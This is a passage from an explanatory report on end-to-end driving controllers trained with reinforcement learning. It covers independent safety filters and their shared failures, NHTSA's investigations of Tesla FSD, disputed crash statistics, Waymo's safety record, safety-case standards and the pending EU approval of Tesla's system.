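S = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V

where r₀ to r₄ are the simulated rewards and V is the network's estimate of the return from then on. A simulated crash ends the sum. The car switches to another action only if its score is at least 0.03 higher, since smaller differences may be noise.

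The search raised DriveRL's average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57, though one of the six tests showed no improvement. It is useful for catching poor choices, but it is a weak safety filter because it uses the same reward as training and does not forbid any action.

Another approach is to make the policy respond to its own uncertainty. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Borhan, Raza and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from noise in the links between the car and other road users, and from disagreement among several networks that predict future reward. The estimate affects how much weight the policy gives to each road user and how freely it explores during training. They report more successful drives and fewer infractions in simulated towns with varied weather. But the uncertainty signal is part of the controller, so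 it cannot serve as an independent check. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian, it has no link to that pedestrian, and the networks may all predict reward as if the road were clear.

### When the checker misses the same pedestrian

A safety filter prevents a collision only if it detects a danger that the policy misses. Like a redundant detector, it is much less useful if it tends to fail when the policy does.

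Suppose the policy misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the checker, tested alone, misses one in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in ten million. But if the checker uses the same image encoder, it might miss nine out of ten of the pedestrians the policy misses. Both then miss about one pedestrian in 11,000, which is only slightly better than the policy alone.

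A filter can also share the policy's false detections. One that used the labels from Toromanoff's encoder would have treated the sun's reflection as an obstacle too.

The American robotaxi company Waymo has made a safety filter central to its case against pure end-to-end driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since its newer rivals hope to catch up by using end-to-end systems.

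Waymo's checker is based on AI, so it is not the small, provable program that the original argument requires. It may also share some sources of error with the driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the company's underlying model produces both the car's paths and signals for checking them. This does not prove that the checker and the driver fail together, since the checker may well have other inputs. Waymo does not say in either post how often the checker intervenes or how often it and the driver miss the same hazard.

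Separate sensors are the most convincing remedy. Lidar can measure that something solid is ten metres ahead whether or not a network has learned to recognise it, so a filter with lidar could stop the car for a fallen ladder that the camera policy ignores. But the filter also has to ignore spray and exhaust fumes, track moving objects, predict where they will go and work out which lane they are in. A filter that does all this and has a planner for emergencies is most of a modular driving system. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* accepts this, and requires at least two independent subsystems to detect every object.

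The learned policy would still be useful in such a car. If it detects headlights reflected from a wall, it can slow down for a hidden vehicle that the filter has not detected. It can't use what it learns from images to overrule the filter. However, most of the safety argument would depend on the modular part, and a car with only cameras would have much less to support that argument.

### False alarms and emergency stops

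A filter that checks ten plans per second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, the car brakes or swerves needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is 360 false alarms a day. Some would be harmless, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can make the filter less sensitive, but it then misses more real dangers.

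RSS has the same trade-off even with perfect sensors. If the car assumes that others might brake extremely hard, it must leave a gap so large that it obstructs traffic. The 40.5-metre gap in the example is 1.6 seconds, and the Mobileye researchers note that motorway drivers commonly leave much less than 1.5 seconds. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car might have to brake each time to restore it. Koopman and colleagues warn that very conservative values could make a car safe but annoyingly timid.

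Rejecting a plan also helps only if a better one exists. At 25 metres per second, a car that brakes at 0.6g needs 53 metres to stop. If the filter first detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and the car brakes instantly, it still reaches the pedestrian at about 16 metres per second, or nearly 60 kilometres per hour. Traffic in the next lane may make swerving impossible. If the filter intervenes because the cameras have become unreliable, a camera-only car has to use those same cameras to find somewhere to stop.

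Hu and colleagues tested a method in which a second learned policy takes over in dangerous situations. Its average cost was 14.18 per drive, only slightly lower than the 15.25 of unconstrained PPO. They explain that the second policy has trouble learning what to do in those situations. A fixed emergency manoeuvre is easier to check, but it can be the wrong response, for example if it stops the car on a railway crossing.

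### Policies that rely on the filter

Reinforcement learning can also teach a policy to depend on its filter. If the filter brakes for every pedestrian during training, a policy that ignores pedestrians never hits one and so never receives the crash penalty. It may even earn more reward than a careful policy, because it slows down only when the filter forces it to. A shield that offers only safe actions has a similar effect, since the policy is never trained on the consequences of unsafe ones.

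The car may pass every test in which the filter works. But if low sun blinds the filter on a real road, the car is left with a policy that never learned to drive cautiously on its own. This can happen even if the filter has its own sensors, because the policy comes to depend on the filter during training.

Training without the filter prevents the policy from learning to rely on it, but creates a distribution shift when engineers add the filter later. After an emergency stop, the car may be standing across a lane marking with traffic approaching, and the policy has never practised driving away from that position. A compromise is to train with the filter for part of the time and deduct reward whenever it intervenes, so that the policy learns both to avoid interventions and to recover from them. Developers can then run the same simulated drives with the filter on and off. If crashes are much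 more common with it off, the policy is relying on the filter, and the car has little protection when the filter fails.

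## The record on public roads and the case for approval

Large neural networks can already steer millions of cars on public roads. The cars' crash records come from real weather and traffic, which no simulator fully reproduces. But the records reveal little about reinforcement learning, because the companies disclose very little about how they train their networks.

### Which commercial systems are end-to-end

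Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the largest deployed camera-based end-to-end controller. Tesla wrote in its 2024 release notes for version 12 that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, also treats FSD as an end-to-end system. Despite its name, the version that Tesla sells to car owners is a driver assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

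The role of reinforcement learning in FSD is unknown. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, has described using a learned simulator for reinforcement learning, but Tesla has not published a reward function or said which parts of the network this training changed.

The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end controllers. One of its founders, Alex Kendall, led the 2018 experiment with the small electric car, but that experiment does not show how Wayve's current products work. Nissan's planned system, built around Wayve's software, has radar and lidar as well as cameras, and it is not public how much reinforcement learning contributes to it.

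Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, according to a Smart Cities Dive comparison with Tesla. Waymo has said that its training includes reinforcement learning in simulation, but its cars also have the separate checking layer discussed earlier, so their driving is not purely end-to-end. Xiaomi has advertised reinforcement learning in the driver assistance it sells. Its DriveZero research does not show what runs in customers' cars, and the road trial did not use the camera policy.

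The crashes and crash rates below are therefore evidence about large learned controllers in general and, in Tesla's case, about relying on cameras, but they don't count for or against reinforcement learning.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has been investigating FSD's behaviour in poor visibility since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

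Tesla began removing radar from its driving system in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras are working badly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

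Several different faults could produce such a crash. If the sun wipes out the part of the image that contains the vehicle ahead, the limit is in the sensor, because training cannot recover the missing information, though radar could still measure the distance. If the vehicle is faint but visible, the network is at fault for missing it. The controller is also at fault if it keeps the car at 90 kilometres per hour when the camera is blinded, since it could slow down. NHTSA's inquiry concentrates on another part of the system, the software that should have warned the driver.

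A warning has to come early to be useful. At 25 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 metres before braking and another 53 metres while stopping at 0.6g, so the alert must come about 90 metres before a stationary obstacle. If it comes only 25 metres before, the car reaches the obstacle in one second, before the driver has braked.

The warning software seems to be a learned monitor that depends on the same cameras as the driving network. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the software's training data, and how often the software missed real problems or raised false alarms. The monitor gives little protection if it fails in the same conditions as the network.

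Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an improved version the next day. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA did not know which cars had this technique when it upgraded the inquiry.

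In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether efforts to stop unnecessary braking made the system miss more real dangers, a trade-off that every safety filter faces. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The agency was still gathering evidence at that point and had not concluded there was a defect.

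NHTSA asked in detail about the data behind the warning software, but not about how Tesla trained the driving network. That is understandable in an inquiry about warnings, though even complete answers might not reveal why the network kept driving.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

Poor visibility is less likely to explain the second group of incidents. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

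In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and collided with another vehicle. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

These details suggest that the fault was in the learned software or its map data rather than the cameras. A car stopped at a light usually has a good view of it, and random sensor noise would not repeatedly cause trouble at the same junction. The network might have associated the car's lane with the wrong light, or it might have started moving because traffic in the next lane did, an example of causal confusion. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. Fixing the problem in Joppa also does not show that the network now handles similar junctions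 elsewhere.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, some of which may describe the same events. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do.

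These answers may not explain why an end-to-end controller ran the red light, because its policy may not have used the list of perceived lights. If the light was correctly detected as red, that would rule out one simple explanation, but engineers still wouldn't know why the car drove on. They could learn more by replaying the recorded video with the light or the neighbouring cars edited out.

The investigation has moved slowly. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and expected to analyse only ten incidents a week after that, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The agency extended the deadline for most answers to 23 February. Both inquiries were still open in June, when the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, cited them in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*.

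In October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles, four reports and no crashes. The allegation is supported by three video links and has not been confirmed so far.

### "Seven times farther between crashes"

A list of crashes does not give a crash rate, and cars using FSD cover enormous distances. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla told regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Tesla executives have also called FSD up to ten times safer than a human.

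A Reuters review of the correspondence found several invalid comparisons behind these figures. For example, researchers consulted by Reuters objected that the sevenfold figure assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle on American roads and that each is at least seven times safer than the car it replaces. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a forecast, but the ratio itself is also hard to interpret because the two groups differ in their roads, cars and drivers, and possibly in which crashes are counted.

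A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose all drivers, human or not, have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns. One group does 90% of its driving on motorways and the other only 30%. Their overall rates are

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles

The first group appears 2.4 times as safe although it is no safer on either kind of road. If its statistics also omit half of the crashes that would be counted for the other group, the ratio rises to 4.8. If its cars also crash a third less often because they are newer, the ratio rises to about 7.2. A sevenfold difference can therefore arise without any contribution from the driving software, though these numbers do not estimate the error in Tesla's figures.

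The supervising driver is an even bigger problem when judging the controller. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every five million miles. That is an excellent record for the driver and software together, but without the driver the car would crash 100 times as often. Supervision can also work badly, because people tend to become less attentive when they watch a reliable machine.

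ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) cites the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevents crashes. Features such as automatic emergency braking do prevent crashes, but European law already requires them. A fair test of FSD would therefore compare the same cars on the same roads with FSD on and off, keeping emergency braking active throughout.

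Waymo's evidence is much stronger because its robotaxis have no one at the wheel. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers limited the comparison to the kinds of street where Waymo operates and adjusted for minor injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

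Waymo's record is good evidence that a car with learned software can be safer than human drivers in a defined area. It does not show the same for a camera-only end-to-end controller, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and an independent check on each path. The serious-injury result is imprecise, and the mileage calculation given earlier shows that the cars have not driven far enough to compare death rates directly.

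A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The construction-zone problem does not contradict the 2025 comparison, which excluded motorways, but it shows why nobody should apply the comparison's results to roads it did not cover.

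### What a safety case has to show

Crash statistics are available only after a system is on the road, so approval also depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Four documents set out much of what a safety case should contain.

| Document | Applies to | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Functions that can be dangerous even when no part is broken | Find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
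| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the AI, justify its data and tests, and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Write a complete safety case, have it independently assessed, and track whether its assumptions hold |
| UN Regulation 171 | Assistance systems that a driver supervises | Monitor the driver, pass audits and tests, and report on safety in use |

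The first three are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The UN regulation is a condition of approval in the countries that apply it, including EU members.

ISO 21448 fits the glare crashes well, because nothing in the car was necessarily broken. Suppose a car meets dangerous glare once in 1,000 hours of driving, the warning software misses it one time in 100, and the driver then fails to react one time in ten. If the failures are independent, glare causes one crash per million hours. But the sun that blinds the cameras is probably shining into the driver's eyes too. If that makes the driver fail half the time instead, there are five times as many crashes. The safety case would need measurements of how drivers perform in glare, not just in good conditions.

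For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the argument would also have to cover the reward and the simulator. A review of the training images would not show that a policy can crash often and still earn a high reward, or that every simulated driver brakes courteously. ISO/PAS 8800's requirement for evidence about data best suits networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. A simulator produces new examples in response to the policy, so its developer has to justify the program that generates them.

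None of the four documents requires a maker to explain why a network chose a particular action. Explanations can support the argument, and ISO/PAS 8800 describes explainability as a useful property, but a maker may rely on tests, monitoring and limits on use instead. This seems reasonable. Heat maps and written reasons have often turned out to be misleading, so it would be a mistake to approve a car because its explanations sounded sensible.

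Regulators do insist on the simpler requirement that drivers know in time what the car is about to do. In the red-light inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether FSD gave drivers enough notice of its manoeuvres to intervene. Displaying the planned path on the dashboard can provide this notice without revealing the reason for the plan.

### The Dutch approval and the European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. European rules had no category that fitted it, so RDW used a procedure for new technology, which requires the maker to show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. The approval applies only in the Netherlands until the EU's member states vote on it, though other countries may recognise it before then.

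Traficom lists the main departures from existing rules. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on all kinds of road, and the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. Some requirements also do not fit because they assume a separate system for each function. For example, an end-to-end controller has no separate lane-keeping system to test.

RDW tested FSD for more than 18 months on its own track and on public roads. It bases its case for approval on these tests and on how the car monitors the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW concludes that this strict monitoring makes FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, and that using FSD correctly improves road safety.

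The monitoring may well be better than a sensor that only detects a hand resting on the wheel, but a driver who is looking at the road can still react too late. Traficom points out that a hands-off driver first has to grip a wheel that may be turning. ETSC asked RDW to publish measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times. Those measurements would test the most important part of RDW's argument.

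ETSC also asked RDW whether it knew of the two American investigations. RDW has said publicly that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. If so, the American crashes and Tesla's favourable American statistics are equally weak evidence about the European version's safety. RDW told Reuters that it did not rely on those statistics (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*).

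Even sound statistics about average American drivers would not settle the legal question, because the law requires a comparison with the current safety rules. The most relevant evidence would compare how often drivers of similar cars crash when using FSD and when using an approved hands-on system. Nobody has published such a comparison for European roads.

The speed setting has been the most contentious feature. Tesla's system originally let the driver set a maximum speed up to 50% above the detected limit. Tesla argued that the car might otherwise drive too slowly when it misread a sign, or obstruct speeding traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). Traficom added that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it has not been trained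 for, which could include driving unusually fast for the surroundings.

Tesla has since cut the maximum speed to 10% above the limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking distance at the maximum speed has fallen from 2.25 to 1.21 times the distance at the limit. The company has also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla made these improvements because regulators could withhold approval.

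Member states may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French transport minister announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour. France had earlier said it would oppose the system in its original form. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

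Traficom's overall view of FSD was positive. It found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. Its remaining doubts were about whether drivers could correct the system's mistakes on Finland's winding and slippery roads.

ETSC's broader objection is that the vote will affect more than one company. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the EU authorises the system, the European Commission has to propose matching changes to UN Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same exemptions. Their controllers might have different sensors and training, so evidence about Tesla's network would not show that they were safe, and each would still need its own tests.

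ETSC wanted countries to wait for safety data from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). A few months of driving by a small fleet could reveal common faults and show how drivers behave, but it would provide almost no evidence about deaths. Waiting would also mean more crashes if the system does prevent them. The case for delay would be weaker if RDW had published its test results.

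### What outsiders are allowed to check

RDW has refused to explain how it measured safety because it considers the details Tesla's commercial secrets. Kirkham and Mannes found that Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its network and training methods, but it is much harder to see how a competitor would benefit from knowing how many kilometres RDW drove, how often the test driver intervened, or how quickly drivers took back control. An outsider would need those figures to judge the approval.

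American crash records have similar gaps. Companies must report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, but they can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of the reports as confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. The reports show that a driver assistance system was on, but Tesla had blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and the field for the system's operating area.

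Without the missing description, outsiders cannot tell whether the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, as Toromanoff's simulated car did, or stopped because its driver had become unresponsive. Without the software version, they cannot tell whether an update fixed the fault or introduced it. Without the operating area, they cannot tell whether the car was on a road its maker had designed the system for.

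A system being on during a crash also does not establish that it caused the crash. A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Investigators could clear the software because they had access to the car's data. ETSC complains in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Europe has no equivalent investigator.

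The number of reported crashes may also be too low. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In the low-visibility inquiry, the agency also found that limitations in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting. Late and missing reports make the calculated crash rate lower than the actual rate.

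In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The government does not approve cars before sale, but NHTSA investigates afterwards. Those standards barely cover how a car should drive itself, but NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency has separately proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive.

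Published pass-or-fail tests would be clearly better than none, and they would not require any insight into the network. But a developer can train a learned controller on the test, much as Xiaomi EV trained DriveZero's camera policy to rate paths by the components of the NAVSIM score. If every car must stop for a simulated school bus at one of ten known junctions, a network can learn those ten junctions. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the required behaviour but varying the roads, weather and traffic in each test, and by retesting after major software updates.
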